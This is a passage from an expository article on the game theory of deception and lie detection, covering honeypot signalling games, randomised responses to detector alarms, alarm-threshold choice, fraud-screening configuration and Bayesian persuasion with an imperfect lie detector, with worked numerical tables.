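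The detector raises the share of decoys needed to deter every attack from 41% to 67%. But it also lowers the share below which the attacker attacks everything, from 41% to 19%, so the attacker is more cautious when the share is between 19% and 41%. A defender can therefore sometimes gain when an attacker's detector improves.

The lowest range also appears in a related game in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), where real machines send each signal with a fixed frequency and only the decoys can adapt. If the share of decoys is below a certain threshold, the attacker attacks regardless of the signal.

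### Labels in the middle range

Between 19% and 67%, the defender and the attacker both have to randomise. Each will do so only if it expects the same payoff from both of its actions, so the defender has to lie, and the attacker has to respond, at rates that make the other side's payoffs equal.

The attacker believes every unflagged label and is undecided only about flagged ones, because with the 90/30 detector, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence that a label is true than an alarm is that it is false.

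Let q be the probability that the defender labels a real machine "decoy", and r the probability that the defender labels a decoy "decoy". The attacker is undecided about a flagged machine when the expected gain from attacking equals the expected loss:

flagged "real" label: 15(1 − p)(1 − q)α = 22p(1 − r)β

flagged "decoy" label: 15(1 − p)qβ = 22prα

The left side of each equation counts real machines and the right side counts decoys. In the first equation the real machines' labels are true, so they set off the alarm at rate α, and the decoys' labels are lies, which set it off at rate β. In the second it is the other way round. If k stands for 22p/(15(1 − p)), the odds of a decoy weighted by the stakes, the solution is

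q = (αβk − α²)/(β² − α²)

r = (β² − αβ/k)/(β² − α²)

The defender labels everything "real" at the lower end of the middle range and everything "decoy" at the upper end. In between, the probability of a "decoy" label rises from 0 to 1 for both real machines and decoys. At p = 0.28, k is about 0.57. The defender then labels a real machine "decoy" with probability 0.09 and a decoy "decoy" with probability 0.47, so it disguises about half of the decoys and few of the real machines.

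The table shows what the attacker would see, on average, in a network of 10,000 machines.

| Label and alarm | Real machines | Decoys | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Real", no alarm | 4,592 | 149 | 97% |
| "Real", alarm | 1,968 | 1,342 | 59% |
| "Decoy", alarm | 576 | 393 | 59% |
| "Decoy", no alarm | 64 | 916 | 7% |

The attacker should clearly attack in the first row and withdraw in the last. In the two middle rows, 59% of the machines are real, so the attacker does equally well by attacking or withdrawing. About 21% of all the labels are lies. If the defender disguised more of the decoys as real machines, the attacker would do better to withdraw from every flagged machine labelled "real", and if the defender disguised fewer, to attack them all.

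Readers can check these numbers with the equations in Appendix C of the preprint by Pawlick and colleagues. The sender formulas in its Theorem 3 have 1 − α where β belongs and 1 − β where α belongs. At p = 0.28, those formulas give probabilities of 0.06 and 0.77 instead of the 0.09 and 0.47 that the paper reports. Theorem 2, for conservative detectors, has the reverse error. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) repeats both sets of formulas.

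### A rule the sender cannot exploit

An attacker might use a simpler rule and believe each label unless the alarm sounds, in which case they believe the opposite. With the 90/30 detector, this rule gives the right answer for 90% of lies but only 70% of truths. A defender who learns the rule will therefore always tell the truth, and the attacker will be right only 70% of the time. If the attacker then notices that all the flagged labels are true and starts ignoring alarms, the defender can go back to lying.

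The attacker can avoid this by sometimes believing a flagged label. Let d be the probability of disbelieving one. When the label is true, the attacker goes wrong only if the alarm sounds and the attacker disbelieves the label, so the chance of being right is 1 − αd. When the label is a lie, the attacker is right only if the alarm sounds and the attacker disbelieves the label, so the chance is βd. The defender has nothing to gain by switching between truth and lies if these two are equal:

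1 − αd = βd, and therefore d = 1/(α + β)

For the 90/30 detector, d is 1/1.2, or five in six. The attacker could roll a die after each alarm and disbelieve the label unless it shows a six. A true label then gets the right response 75% of the time, because 70% of true labels set off no alarm and the attacker rolls a six for one in six of the other 30%. A lie also gets the right response 75% of the time, because 90% of lies set off the alarm and the attacker disbelieves five-sixths of those. In general, the attacker is right with probability

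β/(α + β)

whatever the defender does. The defender may even know the rule, as long as they can't predict the roll.

The table compares the die with two simpler rules at different lying rates. Each figure is the percentage of messages the receiver responds to correctly.

| Share of messages that are lies | Believe everything | Believe the opposite of flagged messages | Roll a die after each alarm |
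|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% | 72% | 75% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 75% |

At every lying rate except 25%, one of the simpler rules is more accurate than the die. A receiver who has a good estimate of the lying rate, and knows the sender won't change it, should therefore not randomise. At a lying rate of 10%, for example, believing everything is 90% accurate, while the die is 75% accurate. The die is useful against a sender who would find the weakness in whichever simple rule the receiver chose, because its accuracy never falls below 75%. Accuracy can fall to 70% for reversing flagged messages and to 0% for believing everything.

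In the network with 28% decoys, an attacker who attacks everything gains 4.64 per machine on average. An attacker who believes unflagged labels and reverses flagged ones gains 5.71 if the defender responds by telling the truth. An attacker who uses the die attacks 75% of the real machines and 25% of the decoys, and gains 6.56.

Pawlick and colleagues prove that a receiver who follows the equilibrium rule gets the same expected payoff however the sender behaves. They take this as a sign that the rule works well even against a sender who is not fully rational. But it also means that the receiver gains nothing from the sender's mistakes. In their numerical experiments on the honeypot case, the defender (the sender) almost always does better when the attacker (the receiver) departs from the equilibrium rule.

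The prediction about the sender is less secure. Against an attacker who rolls the die, the defender gets the same payoff from every way of labelling the machines, and so has no immediate reason to choose probabilities of 0.09 and 0.47. But with any other pair, an attacker who worked out the defender's strategy could gain more than 6.56 per machine. A defender who doesn't expect the attacker to work it out may label the machines quite differently, but the attacker's 75% does not depend on how the defender labels them.

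### Detectors that seldom sound

When a conservative detector stays silent, that is weaker evidence than an alarm, so the receiver has to randomise between believing and reversing unflagged messages rather than flagged ones. If a detector flags 70% of lies and 10% of truths, an alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by 7, while silence divides them by only 3. A receiver who believed every unflagged message and reversed every flagged one would be right about 90% of truths but only 70% of lies, so the sender would lie every time.

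To prevent this, the receiver should disbelieve every flagged message and some of the unflagged ones as well. Let u be the probability of believing an unflagged message. The receiver is right about a truth with probability (1 − α)u and about a lie with probability 1 − (1 − β)u. These are equal when u = 1/(2 − α − β), and the receiver's accuracy is then

(1 − α)/(2 − α − β)

For the 70/10 detector, u is five in six, and the receiver is again right 75% of the time. The receiver disbelieves one unflagged message in six to keep the sender from counting on an undetected lie being believed.

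With an equal-error detector, the receiver doesn't need to randomise. If the detector flags 80% of lies and 20% of truths, a receiver who reverses only the flagged messages is right 80% of the time, whether the sender lies or tells the truth. Both formulas also give 80%. How the guaranteed accuracy varies with the alarm threshold therefore matters to anyone who can adjust the detector.

In the middle range, the two types of detector have opposite effects on honesty. If both errors are equally bad for the receiver, the sender tells the truth 75% of the time against the 90/30 detector but only 25% of the time against the 70/10 one. The receiver is right 75% of the time in both cases.

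In *Detection Biases in Bluffing*, Holm (2004) had already found that a better lie detector can increase lying. In Holm's game, the sender sees which of two equally likely states has occurred and makes a statement about it, and the receiver guesses whether the statement is true. When the sender lies, the receiver sees a sign of the lie with probability π. True statements never produce the sign. The sender's equilibrium lying rate is 1/(2 − π), which is 67% when the receiver detects half of all lies and 91% when the receiver detects nine in ten. This matches the result for a conservative detector with α = 0.

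A sender who wants the receiver to be wrong lies more often as detection improves. Silence from a better detector is stronger evidence of truth, so the receiver believes unflagged statements more often. This makes telling the truth less attractive to the sender, who relies more on lies that escape detection. The extra lies don't help the sender overall, because the receiver's accuracy, 1/(2 − π), also rises with π, the probability that the detector catches a lie.

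Holm illustrates this with a captured officer who knows which of two towns their army will attack. Suppose the interrogators convince the officer that they have a machine that detects 90% of lies, and that they believe in it themselves, though no such machine exists. The theory predicts that the officer will lie about 91% of the time, so the interrogators should defend the town that the officer did not name. Holm admits that an officer who saw through the trick could tell the truth, and the interrogators would then defend the wrong town.

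Holm's 2004 proofs cover equally likely states and equal payoffs. In *Truth and lie detection in bluffing*, Holm (2010) reports that the results also hold when the states are not equally likely or the payoffs are unequal. The detector's signal always reduces the number of equilibria, and only one remains if the signal is likely enough to appear.

### When to ignore the detector

If both errors are equally bad, the receiver should use the message and the alarm only if the guaranteed accuracy is higher than the prior probability of the more likely state. A receiver who ignores both and always guesses that state will be right with that probability. The guaranteed accuracy is β/(α + β) for an aggressive detector and (1 − α)/(2 − α − β) for a conservative one.

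In the earlier guessing game, state A had a prior probability of 60%, and without a detector the receiver's best strategy was to guess A every time. With the 90/30 detector, the receiver could be right 75% of the time. But if the prior probability of A were 80%, the receiver should guess A every time and ignore both the message and the alarm. That strategy is right 80% of the time whatever the sender does, while using the messages would let the sender influence the guess.

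This comparison gives the same boundaries as the five ranges. With equal stakes, the middle range runs from α/(α + β) to β/(α + β), or 25% to 75% for the 90/30 detector. Against a sender who always sends message 1, the receiver would use the same detector when the prior probability of state 1 was between 12.5% and 75%. Against one who always sends message 0, the range would be 25% to 87.5%. An adaptable sender can choose either message, so the detector is useful only where these two ranges overlap.

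When the stakes differ, the receiver should first multiply the probability of each state by the loss from getting that state wrong. With 28% decoys, the resulting weights are 0.28 × 22 = 6.16 for decoys and 0.72 × 15 = 10.8 for real machines. Real machines have 64% of the total weight, which is below 75%, so the attacker should use the detector. With 15% decoys, real machines have 79% of the weight, so the attacker should ignore the detector and attack everything.

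### What the guarantee depends on

The receiver needs to know the detector's error rates to choose the right probability of disbelieving an alarm. Suppose the receiver chooses this probability believing that the detector flags 90% of lies and 30% of truths. If the detector actually flags 40% of truths, the receiver will judge only about 67% of true messages correctly, and a sender who knows this will tell the truth. If it instead flags only 80% of lies, the receiver will judge only about 67% of lies correctly, and the sender will lie. In either case, an error of ten percentage points in one rate lowers the receiver's guaranteed accuracy from 75% to 67%.

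In the model, neither side can change the error rates. Zhang and colleagues describe the detector as a second move by chance. But real senders may make their lies harder to detect. Pawlick and Zhu mention Honeypot Hunter, a program that checks whether internet relays are decoys by trying to connect through them to a false mail server on the user's own computer. A defender who obtained a copy could design decoys that pass this test. The program would then have a lower β, and an attacker who relied on the old figure would believe too many lies.

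The guarantee also requires exactly two states, because with more, a receiver who disbelieves a message still doesn't know which action is right. Zhang and colleagues add an investigation to a game much like Kartik's, in which the state can be any number in a range and lying lowers the sender's payoff. When the sender's reports don't let the receiver distinguish between states in some part of that range, the receiver can investigate and get noisy evidence about where in that part the true state lies.

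The assumption of opposed interests excludes many ordinary senders. A seller who writes fake praise wants the same action whatever the truth is, as does the fraudster who writes to the payments clerk, so the assumption doesn't fit the product reviews that Pawlick and colleagues suggest as an application. A sender whose interests partly match the receiver's may become completely honest. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, studies a receiver who sometimes gets a signal that the sender is lying, and finds that the sender can reveal everything in equilibrium even if the receiver detects fewer than half of all lies. When interests are fully opposed, even a detector that catches 90% of lies can't produce complete honesty.

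Finally, the game has only one round, whereas an attacker may spend months inside a network. Zhang and colleagues note that deceivers often need several rounds to gain a victim's trust, and they model such attacks separately as a game with many stages. Over several rounds, a receiver who finds out which messages were lies can also estimate how often this sender lies. That may be worthwhile because people sometimes lie less often than the standard theory predicts. In a face-to-face experiment described in *Biases in Bluffing* (Holm, 2004), they did so even though they earned money only when the other player guessed wrong. Against someone who lies less than a quarter of the time, a receiver with the 90/30 detector would do better to believe everything than to roll the die, at least until the sender noticed.

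## Setting the detector's alarm threshold

A receiver who runs the detector can often adjust its error rates by changing the score at which the alarm sounds. Lowering this threshold catches more lies but also flags more true messages. If the lying rate is fixed, the best threshold depends on that rate and on the stakes. If the sender's interests oppose the receiver's and the sender adapts how often they lie, the best threshold is the one that makes the detector's two error rates equal, whatever the stakes.

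### When the lying rate is fixed

Suppose the 90/30 detector has two stricter settings. One flags 80% of lies and 20% of truths, and the other flags 70% of lies and 10% of truths. With L again the loss from accepting a lie and C the loss from rejecting a truth, lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile if

ℓL × (rise in β) > (1 − ℓ)C × (rise in α)

The rise in β divided by the rise in α is the slope of the ROC curve. The slope is steep at strict thresholds, where the detector flags only the most suspicious messages, and it flattens as the threshold falls. The receiver should keep lowering the threshold until

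slope of the ROC curve = (1 − ℓ)C/(ℓL)

The table gives the total loss on 1,000 messages when 5% are lies and each rejected true message counts as a loss of 1.

| Loss from each accepted lie | 70/10 setting | 80/20 setting | 90/30 setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 245 | 290 | 335 |
| 20 | 395 | 390 | 385 |
| 50 | 845 | 690 | 535 |

The slope between these settings is 1, because catching one more percentage point of lies means flagging one more percentage point of truths. When 5% of messages are lies, the right side of the equation also equals 1 if accepting a lie is 19 times as bad as rejecting a truth. Below 19, the 70/10 setting is the best of the three, and above 19 the 90/30 setting is. At exactly 19 all three are equally good, so the 80/20 setting never beats both of the others.

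The National Research Council's polygraph figures show how much the best threshold can depend on the base rate. Among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, switching from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches 6 more spies but fails 1,559 more loyal employees. The switch is worthwhile only if missing a spy is at least 260 times as bad as failing a loyal employee. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, the same switch catches 3,000 more guilty people and fails about 780 more innocent ones. It is worthwhile even if missing a guilty suspect is only about a quarter as bad as failing an innocent one.

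Adjusting the threshold to past lying rates is risky if the sender can notice the setting and respond to it. Suppose the two errors are equally bad and the sender has been lying 30% of the time. The formula selects the 70/10 setting, which flags 70% of lies and 10% of truths. A receiver who believes unflagged messages and reverses flagged ones is then right 84% of the time, compared with 80% at the 80/20 setting. But a sender who notices can start lying every time, which lowers the receiver's accuracy to 70%. If the receiver responds by moving to 90/30, the sender can switch to always telling the truth, and accuracy is again 70%. At 80/20 the receiver is right 80% of the time whatever the sender does.

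### When an opposed sender adapts

Pawlick and colleagues describe a detector's setting by two numbers calculated from its error rates:

J = β − α

G = β − (1 − α)

J (Youden's J statistic) measures the detector's *quality*. It is 0 for a detector that sounds at random and 1 for a perfect one. G measures the detector's *aggressiveness*. It is positive for an aggressive detector, negative for a conservative one, and zero for an equal-error one.

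Against an opposed sender, the receiver's equilibrium rule guarantees an accuracy of β/(α + β) with an aggressive detector. Since α + β = 1 + G and β = (1 + G + J)/2, this equals ½(1 + J/(1 + G)). The guarantee for a conservative detector, (1 − α)/(2 − α − β), becomes ½(1 + J/(1 − G)) in the same way. One formula therefore covers every detector:

guaranteed accuracy = ½(1 + J/(1 + |G|))

The guarantee rises with the detector's quality and falls as its two error rates become less equal, whichever is larger. The three settings have the same quality, but their guarantees differ.

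| Setting | J | G | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 80/20 | 0.6 | 0 | 80% |
| 70/10 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 75% |

The 80/20 setting is the best of the three against an opposed sender, although it was never the sole best choice against a fixed lying rate.

The stakes don't affect this ranking. In the game, each state has a fixed stake. For example, the attacker loses 22 by attacking a decoy and 15 by sparing a real machine. The equilibrium rule gives the receiver the same chance of being right in both states, so the expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the average stake, which is the same at every threshold. In the network with 28% decoys, the average stake is 0.28 × 22 + 0.72 × 15, or about 17. Moving from 90/30 to 80/20 cuts the chance of an error from 25% to 20% and raises the attacker's average gain per machine from 6.56 to 7.41.

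Whether the detector is worth using still depends on the prior and the stakes. At the 90/30 setting, it is worth using when the decoy share is between 19% and 67%, and moving to the equal-error setting widens that range to 15–73%. Outside the wider range, no setting of this detector would help, and the attacker should rely on the prior.

### Why the equal-error point stays best along the curve

Moving the threshold of a real detector usually changes J as well as G, so comparing settings of equal quality is not enough to choose the threshold. A short geometric argument covers the general case if the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning it never gets steeper as the threshold falls.

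When randomising with the 90/30 detector, the receiver disbelieves five in six flagged messages. With the 70/10 detector, the receiver disbelieves every flagged message and one in six of the others. Either way, the receiver rejects 75% of lies and 25% of truths. Randomising therefore makes the error rate the same for lies and truths, but at 25% it is higher than the 20% error rate of the 80/20 setting.

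On the ROC diagram, ignoring some alarms moves the receiver in a straight line from (α, β) towards (0, 0), and disbelieving some unflagged messages moves it in a straight line towards (1, 1). The receiver stops where the line meets the diagonal β = 1 − α. A concave ROC curve lies on or above any straight line joining two of its points, so it crosses that diagonal at the same place or higher up. The curve's crossing point is the equal-error point, and no other threshold can guarantee more.

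This holds even if another threshold has a higher J. For example, a detector set to 75/5 has a J of 0.7 and a guarantee of 79%, while the same detector set to 80/20 has a J of only 0.6 but a guarantee of 80%. The argument fails if the curve dips at the equal-error point, but the receiver can fix this by switching at random between the thresholds on either side of the dip.

Pawlick and colleagues reached the equal-error result through numerical experiments rather than the derivation above. In their 2018 preprint, they proposed that the receiver's payoff never falls as J rises with G fixed, and never rises as |G| grows with J fixed. They left the formal proofs for future work, but recommended that a designer who wants to help the receiver choose the threshold that makes the two error rates equal.

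### Which thresholds make senders honest

Pawlick and colleagues proved that if the stakes are equal and the equilibrium is unique, an opposed sender tells the truth at least half the time against an aggressive detector and at most half the time against a conservative one.

The sender's lying rate has to leave the receiver undecided about some of the messages. With the 90/30 detector these are the flagged ones, so flagged lies must be as common as flagged truths:

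ℓβ = (1 − ℓ)α, and therefore ℓ = α/(α + β)

This gives a lying rate of 25%. With the 70/10 detector the receiver is undecided about unflagged messages, so unflagged lies must be as common as unflagged truths:

ℓ(1 − β) = (1 − ℓ)(1 − α), and therefore ℓ = (1 − α)/(2 − α − β)

The lying rate is now 75%. When a detector is aggressive, a sender who wants to mislead its user is tempted to tell the truth, because the truth will often set off a false alarm.

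The same pattern appears when the sender uses one message for everything. By the formulas in Pawlick (2018), in *Game Theory for Cyber Deception*, the 70/10 and 90/30 detectors divide the honeypot network's priors at the same four points. If 15% of machines are decoys, the attacker attacks everything with either detector, but the defender's labels differ. Facing the 90/30 detector, the defender labels every machine "real", which is true of 85% of them. Facing the 70/10 detector, the defender labels every machine "decoy", which is true of 15%.

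For an aggressive detector, the share of true messages, β/(α + β), equals the receiver's guaranteed accuracy. This share is therefore highest just past the equal-error point and falls as the detector becomes more aggressive. At a very sensitive setting of 95/65, the sender tells the truth only 59% of the time. For a conservative detector, the share of true messages is 100% minus the guaranteed accuracy.

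The sender's honesty therefore changes abruptly at the equal-error point. At 81/21 the sender tells the truth 79% of the time, and at 79/19 only 21%, although the receiver's guaranteed accuracy is 79% at both. At exactly 80/20, the sender can tell the truth anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time in equilibrium. A receiver who also wants honest messages can get them with almost no loss of accuracy by making the detector slightly more sensitive than it is at the equal-error point.

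With two states, the receiver in the game has no reason to prefer honest messages, because a source that is wrong 75% of the time is as informative as one that is right 75% of the time, provided the receiver knows which it is. But other people may read the same message without knowing which detector the sender faced. If they take it literally, they will be right 75% of the time when the sender faces the 90/30 detector and 25% of the time when the sender faces the 70/10 one. Honesty also matters more when there are more than two possible states, because the receiver can't simply reverse a lie.

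Pawlick and colleagues suggest that honesty could be a design goal in itself, particularly where people have to decide how far to trust an automated system. They quote a definition of trustworthiness that requires an agent to make its capabilities and limitations clear. But the theorem only weakly supports such a policy, because it concerns two states, equal stakes and a sender who wants the receiver to be wrong. The sender's equilibrium lying rate is also a less reliable prediction than the receiver's accuracy.

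### When a better detector helps the sender

A better detector can leave both sides better off. Pawlick and colleagues compare three detectors of different quality in the honeypot network. The defender does best against the worst detector when 40% of machines are decoys, but against the best detector when 10% are.

The payoffs in Pawlick and Zhu explain why. The defender loses 10 when the attacker breaks into a real machine and gains 1 when a real machine is left alone. An attack on a decoy is worth 5 to the defender, who can study it, and a decoy left alone is worth nothing. When 10% of the machines are decoys, an attacker with the 90/30 detector ignores it and attacks everything. Suppose the attacker instead has a detector that flags 90% of lies and 10% of truths, so it is 90% accurate whatever the share of lies. The table shows the results for 1,000 machines.

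| Attacker's detector | Real machines attacked | Decoys attacked | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/30 | 900 | 100 | −8,500 | 11,300 |
| 90/10 | 810 | 10 | −7,960 | 11,930 |
| Perfect | 900 | 0 | −9,000 | 13,500 |

The 90/10 detector makes the attacker more cautious, which benefits both sides. The attacker saves more by avoiding 90 decoys than they lose by mistakenly sparing 90 real machines. The defender gains 11 for each real machine spared and loses only 5 for each decoy avoided.

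Until the attacker's guaranteed accuracy reaches 86%, the attacker ignores the detector and the defender's total stays at −8,500. At 86%, the defender's total jumps to about −7,500 because the attacker starts to spare some real machines. Further improvements in accuracy reduce the total, and above about 95% the defender would be better off if the attacker had no detector.

The jump also makes the defender's gain fragile. At 86%, the attacker gets the same payoff from attacking everything as from using the detector, so an attacker that wanted to hurt the defender could do so without reducing its own payoff. Pawlick and Zhu give a similar warning about the point at which an attacker without a detector switches from withdrawing to attacking.

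Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders who use deception should not always try to remove every clue to it, since clues can deter attacks. This applies only when the defender's and attacker's payoffs are not exactly opposed. If they were, the defender would lose whatever the attacker gained from a better detector.

### Configuring software against fraud

Fraudsters adapt to a firm's screening, but they are not opposed senders in this sense, because each wants to get away with one particular lie and risks a penalty if caught. *Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared two ways of choosing a threshold for screening them. The decision-theoretic approach estimates the fraud rate and treats it as fixed, while the game-theoretic approach allows for the fraudster's response.

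In the model, the firm chooses a point on the detector's ROC curve and decides how often to audit flagged and unflagged users. If the firm moves first and auditing is cheap enough to be worthwhile, its best plan is to audit every flagged user and nobody else. It should set the detection rate equal to the fraudster's gain divided by the penalty, which is just enough to make fraud unprofitable.

Suppose a successful fraud brings the user £4,000 and costs the firm the same amount, the penalty is £5,000, and an audit costs £100. The firm then needs a detection rate of 80%. With the 80/20 setting and 1,000 honest users, it carries out 200 unnecessary audits, which cost £20,000.

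A firm that uses decision theory could set the threshold too high or too low. If it estimates that 1% of users commit fraud, the slope formula gives the 70/10 setting. A user then gains £4,000 from fraud and faces an expected penalty of only £3,500. If all 1,000 users commit fraud, the firm loses £1.27 million. If the firm estimates 5%, the formula gives the 90/30 setting, which deters fraud but leads to £30,000 of unnecessary audits.

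Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found that firms usually incur lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often makes the software too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Decision theory costs the same or less if the firm and the user choose at the same time, so that the firm can't influence the user by moving first, and the two approaches lead to settings that are close enough. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) had reported the same pattern for software that detects hackers. *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) found that a firm does best when it can move first.

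van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, objected that the comparison was unfair to decision theory. An analyst can draw a decision tree in which the fraud rate depends on the firm's threshold and audits, and in a game where the firm moves first this gives the same answer as game theory. On this view, the mistake is to assume a constant fraud rate. When both sides move at once and have to randomise, a single tree isn't enough. The analyst has to go back and forth between the firm's tree and the user's until they agree, and they may never do so.

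van Binsbergen and Marx also corrected a step in the 2004 solution, which had the firm detect slightly more fraud than necessary so that users would strictly prefer honesty. No smallest such margin exists, so this can't be an equilibrium. In the actual equilibrium the firm detects exactly enough, and users who would do equally well by committing fraud choose not to. A real firm would probably want some margin anyway, since it is unlikely to know the fraudster's gain exactly.

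Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge this difficulty. The game-theoretic approach requires each user's gains and penalties, which are hard to estimate, while decision theory needs only the probability of fraud, which is easier to obtain. A receiver facing a fully opposed sender can find the equal-error threshold without either input. But that threshold would be a poor choice if the fraudster faced a penalty of £10,000 instead of £5,000. A detection rate of 40% would then be enough, and the firm could reach it by using the 70/10 setting and auditing four in seven flagged users, at a cost of about £5,700 instead of £20,000.

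## When the sender always wants the same answer

A used-car dealer wants to make the sale whether or not the car is sound, like a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case or a claimant who wants the insurer to pay whatever the facts. The dealer and the buyer are in conflict only over the faulty cars. How much a lie detector helps the buyer depends largely on whether the dealer can commit in advance to a rule for describing cars.

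Suppose a dealer has 900 cars, of which 300 are sound and 600 faulty. Buyers know these numbers, so their prior probability that any one car is sound is one in three. They will buy a car only if the probability that it is sound is at least one in two. The dealer would sell no cars by saying nothing and 300 by describing every car honestly.

A dealer who can commit to a rule, perhaps by publishing it and having an outsider enforce it, can sell 600 cars. Under this rule, the staff call every sound car "sound", along with half the faulty ones. A car called "sound" is then sound half the time, which is just often enough for buyers to accept it. Economists call the choice of such a rule *Bayesian persuasion*, the title of a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. Mixing truth and lies helps the dealer here because buyers switch from refusing to buying once the chance that a car is sound reaches one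 half. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that when the receiver is trying to estimate the state and the sender's payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's beliefs, the best rule reveals either everything or nothing.

The buyers gain nothing from these descriptions. They decide correctly on 600 cars, buying 300 sound ones and refusing 300 faulty ones. They would also have been right about 600 if they had refused every car.

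### Lying more to offset the detector

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, give the buyers a detector that flags a lie with probability β and never flags a truth. Suppose β is 0.25 and the dealer keeps to the old rule. The detector flags 75 of the 300 lies, so among cars called "sound" without an alarm, 300 are sound and 225 are faulty. Buyers now give such a car a 57% chance of being sound, which is more than the 50% they need to buy. The dealer can therefore lie about 400 faulty cars instead of 300. The detector flags 100 of those lies and misses 300, so the chance falls back to 50% and the dealer again sells 600 cars.

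| β | Faulty cars called "sound" | Sound cars called "faulty" | Cars sold | Faulty cars sold | Buyers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0% | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 93% | 53% | 480 | 180 | 80% |

Until β reaches 0.5, the dealer can cancel every improvement in the detector by lying more. At 0.5 the dealer is calling every faulty car "sound" and has no more lies of this kind to add. In general, the detector starts to help when β is above

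1 − (prior odds that the car is sound)/(odds at which the buyer will buy)

Here the prior odds are 1 to 2 and buyers need even odds, so the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. The threshold is higher when buyers are more doubtful to begin with. If only one car in ten were sound, it would be 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, and a detector that caught 85% of lies would be useless to them.

People who read the descriptions but never see the alarms are worse off with a detector. Without one, 50% of the cars called "sound" really are sound. That share falls to 43% when β is 0.25 and 33% when β is 0.5. At 33%, the description is worthless without the alarm, because the same share of all cars in the lot are sound.

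Min and Ederer suggest that offsetting could explain why Donald Trump made false claims increasingly often during his first presidency, while fact-checkers were watching more closely. But one politician's record fits many other explanations, and someone who picks each claim to suit the occasion has not committed to a rule. Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, also cites evidence of the opposite effect from Nyhan and Reifler (2015) and Lim (2018), whose studies found that fact-checking deterred politicians.

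In the model, a dealer who is caught lying loses only that sale. A large enough penalty would deter the lies, as it would for the fraudsters a firm screens. When β is 0.25, the penalty for each alarm would have to be more than three times the profit on a sale. A weak detector that has no effect by itself can therefore be valuable to buyers who can also punish the dealer.

### Lies about sound cars

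When β is 0.75, a dealer who called every car "sound" would sell the 300 sound cars and the 150 faulty ones that escaped the detector, for a total of 450. Surprisingly, the dealer can sell 480 by also calling some of the sound cars "faulty".

When the dealer calls a faulty car "faulty", the statement is true, so it never sets off an alarm. The dealer could sell faulty cars without risking an alarm if buyers were willing to buy cars called "faulty". Buyers will do so if enough of those cars are sound, so the dealer also calls 160 of the 300 sound cars "faulty".

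| Description and alarm | Sound cars | Faulty cars | What buyers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound", no alarm | 140 | 140 | Buy |
| "Sound", alarm | 0 | 420 | Refuse |
| "Faulty", no alarm | 40 | 40 | Buy |
| "Faulty", alarm | 120 | 0 | Buy |

The dealer loses no sale by labelling a sound car faulty, because the buyer will buy it whether or not the detector catches the lie. An alarm proves that the car is sound. Without an alarm, the buyer can't distinguish the 40 mislabelled sound cars that escape the detector from 40 faulty cars that the dealer has described truthfully, and so buys those too.

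Buyers are now right about 720 of the 900 cars, or 80%. They would have been right about 750 if the dealer had called every car "sound". Once β passes the threshold, buyers' accuracy is 1/(2 − β), the same accuracy that a receiver with this detector can guarantee against a fully opposed sender. A buyer can always use the rule that gives this guarantee or refuse every car, so no dealer can push accuracy below the better of those two options. A fully committed dealer pushes it down to that level.

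As β rises further, the dealer lies more often about sound cars, reaching 81% of the time at β = 0.9. The lying rate for faulty cars dips to about 93% and then climbs back towards 100%. When the detector catches nearly every lie, the dealer lies nearly all the time, and the buyer learns the truth by reversing what the dealer says.

Few real dealers describe sound cars as faulty, and the result holds only under special conditions. Buyers must see the alarms and understand the rule, false statements of either kind must not hurt the dealer's reputation, and commitment must be almost perfect.

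### When commitment is weak

Suppose the published rule binds the dealer for only some of the cars, and for the rest the salesperson says whatever is most likely to produce a sale. Buyers can't tell which cars the rule covers. Min and Ederer measure commitment by the probability that the rule binds, called κ here. Full commitment is κ = 1. Cheap talk is κ = 0, and in that case they assume the equilibrium that is best for the sender. The table shows the buyers' accuracy, calculated with Min and Ederer's formulas.

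| β | κ = 1 | κ = 1/3 | κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Buyers never do better when the dealer's commitment is stronger. But when commitment is weak, a better detector can leave them worse off. In the middle column, accuracy rises to 75% as β approaches 0.25 and then drops to 67%.

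When β is below 0.25, the dealer can't persuade anyone with the word "sound". Even if the rule required complete honesty, it would bind for only 200 of the 600 faulty cars, and the salespeople would call the other 400 "sound". At β = 0.2, 320 of those lies would escape the detector, against 300 true statements, so buyers would refuse. The dealer can then make sales only by calling sound cars "faulty" and waiting for an alarm, which proves that the car is sound. This sells 60 sound cars and no faulty ones. At β = 0.25, only 300 of the 400 lies would escape, which makes "sound" without an alarm just believable. The better detector therefore lets the dealer go back to selling 600 cars, half of them faulty.

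This result should not worry buyers much unless they deal with people who lie in the hope of being caught. If the owners of sound cars called them "sound", buyers would be right 67% of the time on both sides of the drop, so the better detector would do no harm.

At high β, the dealer stops lying about sound cars once κ falls below about 93%. The dealer then calls every car "sound", and buyers gain more from the detector. Lying about faulty cars to offset the detector works with less commitment. At β = 0.4, it still works fully when the rule binds for only one car in six.

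### False alarms

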